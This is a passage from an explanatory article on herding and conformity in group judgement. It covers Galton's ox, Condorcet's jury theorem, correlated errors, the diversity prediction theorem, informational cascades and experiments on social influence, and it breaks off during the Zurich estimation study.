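# Herding and conformity in group judgement: when crowds lose their independence and what restores it

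## What independence means and why averages and votes need it

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a group's pooled judgement to come closer to the truth than most of its members do on their own. This happens because people make different mistakes, many of which cancel when their answers are averaged or counted as votes. Fewer cancel when people make similar mistakes because they copy one another, give in to social pressure or learn from the same source. *Conformity* is a shift in a person's stated or actual judgement towards a group's. *Herding* is the convergence of judgements because people follow one another, whatever their motive. How much accuracy a group loses through either depends on how much of it came from unrelated errors cancelling, which can be calculated fairly exactly for averages and majority votes.

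### Galton's ox

The standard example is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the English statistician Francis Galton described in *Vox Populi* (1907). Competitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote on it their guess of what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards from the organisers, discarded 13 as defective or illegible, and took the median, or middle guess, of the other 787, reasoning that a majority of the entrants would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The published median was 1,207 lb and the published weight 1,198 lb, a miss of 0.8%. Galton thought this "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than one might have expected.

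Galton's published figures contain small errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the working papers and found that the ox weighed 1,197 lb and the median guess was 1,208 lb. The mean guess, which Galton reported only after a reader of the journal asked about it, was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's weight.

The individual entrants did much worse. A quarter of them guessed 1,162 lb or less, a quarter guessed 1,236 or more, and the standard deviation of the guesses was about 62 lb. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one entrant guesses 1,150 and another guesses 1,240, the first is 47 lb too low and the second is 43 lb too high, but their average of 1,195 is only 2 lb too low. If all 787 guesses were independent, with no shared tendency to be too high or too low, their average would typically miss by 62/√787, or a little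 over 2 lb, so hitting the weight exactly took only a little luck.

Galton described the judgements in the Plymouth ox contest as "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory", and compared the average competitor to the average voter. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most of the entrants were probably butchers, farmers and others in the cattle trade, who had to estimate the meat on a living animal as part of their work. Perry-Coste was relying on similar contests in Cornwall and had no list of the Plymouth entrants. The objection is still a good one, because that kind of practice would remove a shared bias. We also can't tell from a single ox whether the entrants' errors were related, because a crowd with closely related errors will sometimes be accurate too.

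### Condorcet's theorem

A yes-or-no question leaves nothing to average, but errors cancel in a majority vote too. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out how in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists the assumptions of the resulting jury theorem:

- there are exactly two options, and one of them is correct;
- every voter picks exactly one option, and the majority decides;
- all voters are equally competent;
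- each is more likely to be right than wrong;
- they vote independently, uninfluenced by one another or by any outside factor.

For groups of odd size, the probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. (With voters who are right only 40% of the time the same arithmetic runs backwards, and 101 of them produce a correct majority about 2% of the time.)

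When voters are not equally competent, adding more of them can make the majority less accurate. If an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two colleagues who are each right 55% of the time, the majority of the three is right only about 75% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that if voters differ but are competent on average, the majority still approaches certainty of being right as the group grows, but not every enlargement is guaranteed to help.

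Independence is the assumption that fails most often. It means that, once the truth is fixed, knowing one person's error doesn't help an observer predict another's. In 1989, Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced a simple way to break it by adding an opinion leader. Each voter copies the leader's choice with some probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgement. Suppose there are 101 voters and the leader, like everyone else, is right 60% of the time. Copying doesn't make any individual voter less accurate, but if voters copy the leader one time in ten, the majority's accuracy drops from 98% to about 91%. At three times in ten it is about 62%, hardly better than one voter.

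When the leader is wrong, a voter who copies three times in ten is right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. This is below one half, so the majority nearly always makes the same error as the leader. To keep the majority right even then, 0.6 × (1 − π) must stay above one half, so π, the probability of copying, must be below 1/6. Karge shows that with an equally competent leader, the correlation between any two votes is π². The limit is therefore a correlation of 1/36, or less than 0.03, which would be easy to overlook in any real committee. Above that limit, additional voters only bring the majority's accuracy closer to the leader's own 60%.

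Votes can lack independence even when voters do not influence one another. Suppose jurors never speak to each other and vote in secret, but all see the same evidence. In three quarters of trials the evidence is straightforward, and each juror is right 70% of the time. In the remaining quarter it is misleading, perhaps because an honest witness has identified the wrong man, and each juror is right 30% of the time. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 jurors is right in only about 75% of trials, because nearly every majority goes wrong when the evidence misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result. Under suitable conditions, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the facts favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither side, and a secret ballot does not raise this limit.

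### How many judges a crowd is worth

For numerical estimates the cost of dependence takes one line of algebra. Let n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error averages zero and has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the *error correlation*. The sum of the errors has a variance made up of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

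To get the average, divide the sum by n, which divides the variance by n²:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The part with n underneath shrinks as the group grows. The part that is just ρσ² stays where it is, however many people join.

Take 100 people whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 10. If ρ is zero, the variance of their average is 100/100 = 1, and the average is typically off by 1. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 100 × (0.2 + 0.008) = 20.8, and the average is typically off by about 4.6. How many independent people would have done equally well? Setting σ²/m equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

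m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here m is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. The hundred people are worth fewer than five. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and stops there.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

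Correlated errors hurt large groups most. A correlation (ρ) of 0.01 takes the equivalent of less than one independent judge from a group of ten and more than nine hundred from a group of a thousand. A committee with correlated errors also gains more from lowering ρ than from adding members. At ρ = 0.2, going from 100 people to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent judge, while keeping the 100 and lowering ρ to 0.05 adds twelve.

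The forecasting researchers Clemen and Winkler reached much the same conclusion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They modelled information sources with jointly distributed errors and found the upper bounds on their combined precision "remarkably low". The formula for m comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to correct for the resemblance between people sampled from the same cluster. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied it to teams of language models that read one another's answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty copies of one small model produced about as much variety of answers as a single copy. They already agreed almost completely before they had exchanged anything, so copying one another can explain little of their agreement.

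The formula gives every pair the same correlation and every person the same weight in the average. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, drop both restrictions. If errors are independent but some people are more precise than others, the best average weights each person by their precision, 1/σ². If errors are correlated, the best weights can be negative for some people. A negative weight uses one person's answer to subtract an error that someone else shares. A crowd can therefore remain wise even when its errors are strongly dependent, but someone has to know the correlations to set the weights, and a committee chair rarely knows them.

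The best possible value of ρ is negative. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) show in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that a crowd outperforms its individual members by the most when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, so that one person tends to guess high where another guesses low. They compare this to hedging in a financial portfolio, and conclude that a less skilled judge who errs differently can help a group more than another good judge who errs like the rest. Negative correlation can greatly improve the average of two people's judgements, but a large crowd has little room for it. The variance of an average cannot fall below zero, so the average correlation among n people cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 people.

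### Diversity and what it proves

People who defend variety of opinion in groups often appeal to another piece of algebra, the diversity prediction theorem of the social scientist Scott Page. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, write it out as an identity among three quantities. *Collective error* is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between each person's estimate and the truth. The *diversity of estimates* is the mean squared distance between each person's estimate and the group's average. Then:

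collective error = average individual error − diversity

To prove it, we write each person's error as the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. We then square each error and take the mean across the group. The cross-terms vanish because differences from an average sum to zero.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 130. Their average is 106.7, so the collective squared error is about 44. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 900, which average 467. The diversity of the guesses, which is their average squared distance from 106.7, is 422. Subtracting the diversity from the average individual error gives the collective error, up to rounding.

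More diversity does not necessarily mean less collective error, because the average individual error usually changes too. If the third person guesses 160 instead of 130, diversity rises from 422 to 1,089, but average individual error rises more, from 467 to 1,367, so the collective error rises from 44 to 278. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) accuses Page of wrongly inferring that more diversity means less error, and points out that the theorem is a form of Pythagoras's. The identity does establish that the collective error never exceeds the average individual error, since diversity cannot be negative. This holds for any set of numbers, including ones that people copied from each other.

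Nobre and Fontanari also looked for a link between diversity and accuracy in data. They drew thousands of random sub-groups from students' guesses about the number of candies in a jar and the length of a paper strip. For the candies, the correlation between diversity and collective error was never above 0.07. For the strip, it ranged from 0.28 in groups of ten to −0.11 in groups of sixty. The algebra already settles the matter, and these correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the guesses about the strip were nearly normally distributed, and the mean and spread of random samples from a normal distribution are unrelated anyway.

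The converse mistake, inferring from a narrower spread of guesses that social influence has damaged the crowd, is more relevant to herding. If the three people who guessed 80, 110 and 130 in the earlier example each learn the group's average and move halfway towards it, their guesses become 93.3, 108.3 and 118.3. Diversity falls by three quarters, from 422 to 106. All three people are now closer to the truth, and average individual error drops from 467 to 150. The average is still 106.7, so the collective error is still 44.

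Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, express this in terms of changes: the change in individual error equals the change in collective error plus the change in diversity. So when people converge, they become more accurate on average unless collective error rises by more than diversity falls. In the example, complete convergence would leave the average member worse off only if it added more than 422 to the collective error. Diversity fell in 90% of 2,236 trials from earlier experiments on shared estimates. A crowd's average can therefore become less accurate while its members become more accurate on average, so a study that measures only one of these errors will miss part of the effect.

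Lost diversity alone, then, does not prove harm. Mahjabin and Baten (2025) make the same point about lost independence in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*. Interaction makes people's errors correlated, but the group's estimate still improves if individual error falls by more than diversity does. To prove harm, one has to show that the average moved away from the truth or that the vote changed for the worse.

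### Independence, diversity and bias

Independence and diversity are easy to confuse, partly because writers on jury theorems use "diversity" for differences in people's backgrounds and sources, which do tend to lower ρ. But independence is different from the spread of estimates. If a hundred good carpenters each measure the same board, their answers will be nearly identical but their errors will be unrelated, so the estimates are completely independent despite having almost no diversity. If half a crowd repeats the figure 60 from one newspaper and the other half repeats 150 from another, the estimates are far apart, but the crowd contains only two judgements.

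Lack of bias is something else again. The variance formula assumed that each person's error averages zero. If everyone leans the same way by an amount b, the expected collective error becomes

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

and no number of people does anything to b². Let the 100 independent people from before each lean 5 too high. Their average now typically misses by about 5.1, where it used to miss by 1. A million such people would miss by 5.0.

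Nobre and Fontanari's experiments show how large b can be among people who guess independently. They asked 139 students to judge the length of the strip and the number of pages in a book. The strip measured 22.4 cm and the average guess was 22.0, an error of 1.8%. The book had 784 pages and the average guess was 561, an error of 28.4%. Since the same students made both guesses, the difference is presumably because people have more practice with lengths than with page counts. For the jar, which held 636 candies, 105 students guessed 531 on average. Five of these guesses picked at random had a 14% chance of averaging within 5% of the truth, but for large groups the chance fell to zero, because the average of a larger group tends to be closer to 531, which is too low.

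Nobre and Fontanari suspect that wise crowds are famous because people pay selective attention to the successes. They may be right, but three tasks at one Brazilian university cannot show how common the failures are, and what counts as a failure depends on what "wise" means. In all three tasks the average beat most of the individual guesses, including 63% of the guesses about a book's page count. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected error than one member picked at random, and even biased crowds usually meet that standard. They reanalysed a study of sports predictions in which the experimenters had deliberately increased people's bias. The crowd still did better than its members, though it was not particularly accurate. That comparison is useful for deciding whether to ask one person or average several, but it does not help someone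 who needs an accurate page count.

A shared lean can count as bias or as correlated error, depending on whether we look at one question or many. On a single question, the lean shifts everyone's answer by the same amount, and the errors around it may be unrelated. Over many questions, if the lean is high on some and low on others, it appears as positive correlation, because when one person is too high the others probably are too. For example, the jurors with the misleading witness were independent but biased in a single trial. Across all the trials, their errors had a correlation of 0.125, although no juror had influenced another.

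### Surowiecki's conditions and the two kinds of influence

The journalist James Surowiecki made these ideas popular in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), which opens with Galton's ox. Surowiecki gave four conditions for a wise crowd:

- diversity of opinion: each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of the known facts;
- independence: the opinions of those around them do not determine what people think;
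- decentralisation: people can specialise and draw on local knowledge;
- aggregation: some mechanism turns the private judgements into a collective one.

The first three conditions mostly help keep ρ low in the variance formula. Surowiecki's independence is narrower than statistical independence because it excludes social influence but not shared evidence, so the silent jurors would satisfy it. The list also doesn't explicitly require that people know something about the question or that their errors point in different directions. In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) note that no amount of diversity helps a population that is completely ignorant or whose opinions are heavily skewed.

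When guesses are skewed, the choice of average matters a good deal. Mavrodiev and his co-authors describe data from students in Zurich who estimated geographical facts and crime statistics. Most guesses were low and a few were enormous. The ordinary average was closer to the truth than individuals' first estimates in only 21.3% of cases. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so reduces the influence of the enormous guesses, was closer in 77.1%.

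Ordinary social life strains independence more than any of Surowiecki's other conditions. *Social influence* is any change in a person's judgement caused by learning what others judge or do, and social psychologists divide it by motive. Under *informational influence*, people follow others because they treat others' judgements as evidence. A visitor to an unfamiliar town may pick the fuller of two restaurants for this reason, and may well be right to do so. Under *normative influence*, people follow others to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. A junior doctor who doubts a diagnosis may keep quiet on the consultant's round without having changed their mind.

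Informational and normative influence can both raise ρ. Informational influence changes what people believe, and it can make each of them more accurate, as it did for the three guessers who moved halfway to their average. Normative influence can change what people say without changing what they believe, and the group then loses information that its members still have. The two also need different remedies. A secret ballot removes much of the reason to please the majority, but it doesn't reduce informational influence on a voter who already knows how the others voted.

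## How people who judge one after another come to copy

A voter who has seen how others voted may have good reason to follow them, even without pressure to conform. In two economic models of this, people choose one after another and each sees the earlier choices. Before long, it makes sense for the next person to copy the others and ignore her own evidence, and everyone after her is in the same position. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, called such a run of choices an *informational cascade*, and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, called it herd behaviour. The people in these models reason correctly, want the same thing and don't care about fitting in. Their only handicap is that they can't see the evidence behind the others' choices.

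### A queue with signals that are right 70% of the time

Suppose that one of two options, A or B, is better, and that each is equally likely to be. Each person gets an independent private signal, such as a tip from a friend, which is right 70% of the time. People choose in turn, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by her own signal.

The first person follows her signal, so her choice reveals it. If the second person's signal agrees, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and she follows her own. Either way, the people after her can work out her signal too.

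Now suppose the first two both chose A. The third person knows of two signals for A before she considers her own. If hers favours B, the count is two to one, and A is still the better bet, with a probability of 70%. She therefore chooses A whatever her signal is, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. The fourth person has only the same two signals and her own, so she also chooses A, as does everyone after her.

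If the first two disagree, their signals cancel and the third person is in the position of the first. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one option leads by two. From a position of balance, the next two signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. A split only restarts the process, so

probability of a wrong cascade = 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155

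Cascades start quickly. On average it takes between three and four people, and the chance that none has started after ten is 0.42⁵, or 1.3%. The people further back add nothing to the accuracy of the majority, as a comparison with a secret vote on the same signals shows:

| Number of people | Majority wrong when they choose in sequence | Majority wrong when they choose alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
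| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 25 | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| 101 | 15.5% | 0.001% |

A queue of any length is about as accurate as five people voting independently. But nobody in the queue has a selfish reason to stop copying, because a person who joins a cascade is right 84.5% of the time and would be right only 70% of the time on her own.

The figure of 15.5% depends on how people settle ties. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch had them toss a coin, and by their formula the cascade is then wrong 24.7% of the time. Errors are more common because the second person sometimes agrees with the first by luck, and later people cannot tell this from real agreement. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues point out in a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), that slight overconfidence helps. Someone who overrates her own signal a little will follow it where a well-calibrated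 person would toss a coin, which gives everyone after her better information.

In Banerjee's example of two neighbouring restaurants, everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels the first diner's, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. All 100 end up at A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone else. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to the others a "herd externality".

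This is why Banerjee concludes that people who did not yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In the 70% example, if the first eleven choose independently, everyone after them is right at least 92% of the time, but each of the eleven is right only 70% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues' review cites research on transplant waiting lists in which patients refused good kidneys because those ahead in line had turned them down. A patient far down the list sees many refusals, but some of the earlier patients may have refused only because others had done so before them.

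### Why cascades break easily

A cascade of a thousand people contains no more evidence than the lead of two that started it. A person who reasons correctly knows this, so she is 84.5% sure that the crowd is right, however many people have joined. Suppose a newspaper publishes a test that favours B and is as reliable as one person's private signal. The test cancels one of the two signals for A. The next person whose own signal favours B then finds the evidence balanced and chooses B, even though a thousand people have chosen A.

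Cascades break more easily than other kinds of conformity. When people copy to avoid punishment, or because they benefit from doing the same as others (as with driving on the same side of the road), each new follower makes the pattern harder to break. Bikhchandani and his co-authors proposed cascades partly to explain why some widespread habits collapse so suddenly. They also calculated how much a small amount of public evidence would help. If each signal is right 75% of the time and people break ties by tossing a coin, the thousandth person has a 0.81 probability of being in a correct cascade. This rises to 0.86 if, on average, one further signal becomes public over the thousand choices, and to 0.98 if ten do.

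The real-life examples that Bikhchandani and colleagues give are less convincing than their arithmetic. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because the hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers decided that the hybrid tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that this was a mistaken cascade that corrected itself. It may have been, but a threefold yield is a good reason to try a seed without copying anyone, and the villagers could taste the corn for themselves.

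Public evidence that arrives before anyone has chosen can do harm. Suppose the first person's signal is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and they all know it. The second person no longer faces a tie when their signals conflict, because the first person's is slightly better, so she copies. Everyone else copies too, and the whole queue is right 71% of the time, where it would have been right 84.5% of the time with a slightly worse-informed leader. A public announcement of the same quality at the start has the same effect. The 2021 review notes that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts use a similar order. (Panels advising the US drug regulator also used to vote one after another.)

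Cascades usually need coarse choices as well. A diner can only pick A or B, so the people behind her can't tell whether she is 55% or 95% sure. If each person named a probability instead, even a small difference in her private signal would show in her answer, and those behind her could go on learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the review that a continuous range of choices usually prevents cascades for this reason. Banerjee's formal model is an exception, because it rewards only the exact right choice. A person who moves slightly away from an earlier choice gets nothing if that choice was right, so she copies it exactly. Very strong private signals also help, because a few people who are nearly certain will ignore the crowd when it is wrong, and the others will notice.

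### When people count copies as evidence

If the members of a rational herd are 99% sure, they are right 99% of the time. A theory of rational cascades therefore cannot explain why large numbers of people are often certain of something false, though it can explain crowds that are often wrong but not very confident.

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, get this result by changing one assumption. Their "naive" people treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's private information, forgetting that earlier people were watching others too. If 100 people walk into restaurant A one after another, a naive observer infers 100 private signals in its favour, whereas a rational observer infers two.

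In the 70% queue, treating each earlier choice as a separate signal changes nobody's choice, and the cascade is still wrong 15.5% of the time. But it makes people far too sure. After ten choices of A in a row, the odds that A is better are 49 to 9, or about 5 to 1. A naive person multiplies the odds from all ten choices and gets nearly 4,800 to 1. The newspaper's test, which would have broken the rational cascade, doesn't change a naive person's mind, so a wrong cascade is harder to correct.

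Naivety does the most damage where rational people would have found the truth. Suppose people state how confident they are, and private signals vary in strength, so a confident statement might come from one very strong signal. A rational person adds her own signal to the latest statement alone, because that statement already includes everything before it. A naive person adds hers to the sum of all the earlier statements. The third person therefore counts the first person's signal twice, the fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times.

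Suppose ten people each have a signal that is right 70% of the time. The first two signals favour the wrong answer and the next eight favour the right one. A rational tenth person has a balance of six signals for the right answer and is 99.4% sure of it. If everyone is naive, the second person's statement already combines both wrong signals, and the third person adds it to the first person's statement, so she counts the first signal twice. Her own correct signal leaves her with the equivalent of two signals for the wrong answer. The later correct signals slow the growth of the error but don't stop it, and the fourth person has the equivalent of four wrong signals, the fifth eight and the tenth 256.

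In Eyster and Rabin's simulations of their main example, people became fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time. They also describe three people who take turns forever and receive a new private signal each time. Each would eventually learn the truth alone, but by watching one another they may all settle on the wrong answer. Naive observers can therefore do worse than people who see nobody, while rational observers never do worse on average. Eyster and Rabin present total naivety as a deliberate simplification, and some of its predictions are too extreme for real people. But the underlying mistake is easy to make, because avoiding it requires working out who had seen whom. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) stress that a rational person usually imitates only to a limited degree, because much of what a crowd does is itself imitation and adds no new evidence.

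### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the model into an experiment in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They used two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b"s. The throw of a die decided which urn to use. Each of six students drew a ball in private, looked at it and put it back, so that each had a signal that was right two times in three. They then guessed the urn in a random order, each hearing the earlier guesses, and a correct guess earned $2. In 56 rounds the early guesses were unbalanced enough for a cascade to be possible, and one formed in 41 of them. Some of these cascades were wrong, as the theory predicts. (By the calculation above, signals of this quality should produce a wrong cascade 20% of the time.)

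Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and also tried paying people for agreeing with the group, which again produced many cascades. But with symmetrical urns like these, a person who only counts the earlier guesses makes the same choice as one who calculates the probabilities. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, designed a test to tell the two apart and found little sign of rational updating. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

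Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, then combined the data from 13 such experiments. Players sometimes guess carelessly, so ignoring them can be wise. Weizsäcker therefore estimated from the data how often each choice was correct in each situation. When players would have done better to follow the others than their own signal, they still followed their own signal in most cases. Weizsäcker calculated that they earned only slightly more in these situations than they would have by choosing at random. On average, players abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

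Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, thought this too harsh. Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the signals from the sample, although the experimenters had set it and told the players what it was. Using the true values and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they found that players followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. Players trusted their own signal in 92% of the cases where they should have. The average player switched to following others at odds of about 1.6 to 1.

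Players earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid, which Ziegelmeyer and colleagues call moderately successful learning from others. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if the best choice is right 65% of the time, a coin toss earns 77% of what the best choice would. In both analyses the error is in the same direction, with people giving their own evidence too much weight and other people's choices too little.

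These experiments count against the claim that people herd by nature. A general urge to imitate should make people follow others too much, but the players followed too little. Those who joined cascades mostly had good reason to. Following too little also does some good, because each person who sticks to her own signal gives those after her something to learn from.

The experiments don't rule out other kinds of herding. A ball from an urn is unusually clear private evidence, because the players knew exactly how reliable it was. They also had little reason to care what the others thought of them. People with only a vague hunch, or with a boss in the room, may follow others more readily. The 2021 review also describes an experiment in which professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade went along with other people's incorrect choices against their own signals.

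The experiments do not rule out naive herding either. Eyster and Rabin argue that researchers have paid too much attention to how people weigh their own signal against everyone else's. The accuracy of a long queue depends more on how people weigh the early choices against the later ones. Someone can trust other people too little overall and still count the first few choices many times over.

### Votes cast in sequence

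When a committee votes aloud around a table, each member after the first hears earlier votes before casting their own. Earlier experiments had people vote alone, see the other votes and then change their own if they wished, and seeing the votes improved the group's choice. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) predicted the opposite for groups whose members see the earlier votes before casting their first one, because an early mistake can then spread.

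Frey and van de Rijt tested this in a laboratory with questions that had two possible answers. Some participants could see how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, and others could not. Their appendix lists how often the majority was correct on the 25 questions in each session. In the first four sessions, the influenced majorities were right 21, 17, 19 and 21 times, and the independent ones 24, 24, 21 and 22 times. In total, the influenced majorities were right 78 times out of 100 and the independent ones 91 times. The independent majorities did better in every session of the experiment except one, which was a tie.

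Yet the people who could see the earlier votes were more often right as individuals. The cascade model predicts both results. In the queue of 101, copying raises nearly everyone's accuracy from 70% to 84.5%, but lowers the accuracy of the majority vote from almost 100% to 84.5%.

The same information can help or harm a group's judgement, depending on the order of events. When everyone votes alone first, an early mistake is one vote among many, and people who then revise are responding to the whole group's evidence. But if people vote in sequence, an early mistake may be all that the second and third voters respond to.

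Real groups may still correct themselves if enough people answer. Frey and van de Rijt ran a second experiment online, with 100 people answering each question, according to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*. On easy questions, the group eventually overcame early mistakes. On difficult ones, if the first couple of people got it wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 answers. This is probably because more people are sure enough to ignore the tally when a question is easy. If so, voting in sequence is riskiest on difficult questions, where a group most needs many opinions.

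A fixed order of speaking is part of the problem. *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* (Bate, Pilgrim and Mann, 2026) models people who gather evidence at the same time and decide whenever they feel confident enough. The first decision sets off a wave of others from people who were already leaning that way. Those who still hesitate reveal that their evidence points in the other direction, and everyone can take this into account. In this model the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, without the limit that a fixed order imposes, although the average member does best in a group of limited size. The waves often leave some people undecided, especially in small groups and when the first decision was wrong, and those people then choose less accurately. So far this is a mathematical result, which assumes that everyone sees every decision immediately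 and knows how the others reason.

### Songs and up-votes

Cascades make outcomes depend on the order in which evidence arrives, which economists call *path dependence*. Two signals for A followed by two for B lead everyone to choose A, while the same four signals in the opposite order lead everyone to choose B. Observing this in real life would require running history more than once, which online experiments can approximate.

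For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to unknown songs and download them. Some visitors saw no download counts. The others were divided among separate copies of the market and saw how often earlier visitors to their own copy had downloaded each song. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could have almost any level of success.

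In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

A song has no correct number of downloads in the way that an ox has a correct weight, so these results should not be counted as failures of the wisdom of crowds. The best available comparison is how well a song does among people who can't see any download counts, and that measures what an uninfluenced crowd likes. Visitors who preferred popular songs may have been making a reasonable guess about where to start listening, or may have enjoyed a song more because others did. The experiments are good evidence that early choices can decide later ones, but they do not show that visitors made a mistake or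 ignored private evidence in the way the cascade model describes.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave random ratings to contributions on a social news site and reported the results in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). Because the ratings were random, any effect on later ratings had to come from influence rather than quality. A false positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average, though the size of the effect varied with the topic. Negative ratings did not accumulate in this way, because other users corrected them. A simple cascade model cannot explain this difference, since it treats positive and negative ratings alike. Perhaps users were more willing to correct an unfair negative rating than an undeserved positive one.

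## When seeing other people's estimates helps a crowd and when it misleads it

A group can avoid the cascades described in the last section if everyone answers alone first, then sees the others' answers and revises. Researchers have disagreed since 2011 about whether revising this way makes estimates better or worse. Some measured the accuracy of the group's average and others measured the accuracy of its members, and the groups they studied also differed in who could influence whom.

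### The Zurich experiment

The disagreement began with an experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in isolated cubicles, in 12 sessions of 12 people. The students answered six questions about facts that few of them would know exactly, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They gave five answers to each question, one after another, and what they saw between answers depended on the condition:

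- no information: only their own previous answer;
- aggregated information: also the arithmetic mean of the group's 12 latest answers;
- full information: all 12 answers, with a chart of how each person's had changed.

Every session used each condition for two of the questions. An answer within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, with smaller sums for answers within 20% and 40%. The students earned nothing for agreeing with one another and didn't learn the truth before the fifth answer. They also couldn't see or talk to one another, so nearly all the influence must have been informational.

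These are the Zurich data in which, as mentioned earlier, the arithmetic mean did badly and the geometric mean did well. The first answers to each question show why:

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss population density (per km²) | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Border with Italy (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| New inhabitants of Zurich, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
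| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

Many students were unsure of the order of magnitude. If three people guess 10, 100 and 1,000, the arithmetic mean is 370 and the geometric mean is 100. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured all errors on a logarithmic scale. This is reasonable, but the geometric mean was too low on all six questions, so the crowd had a shared bias that more students would not have removed.

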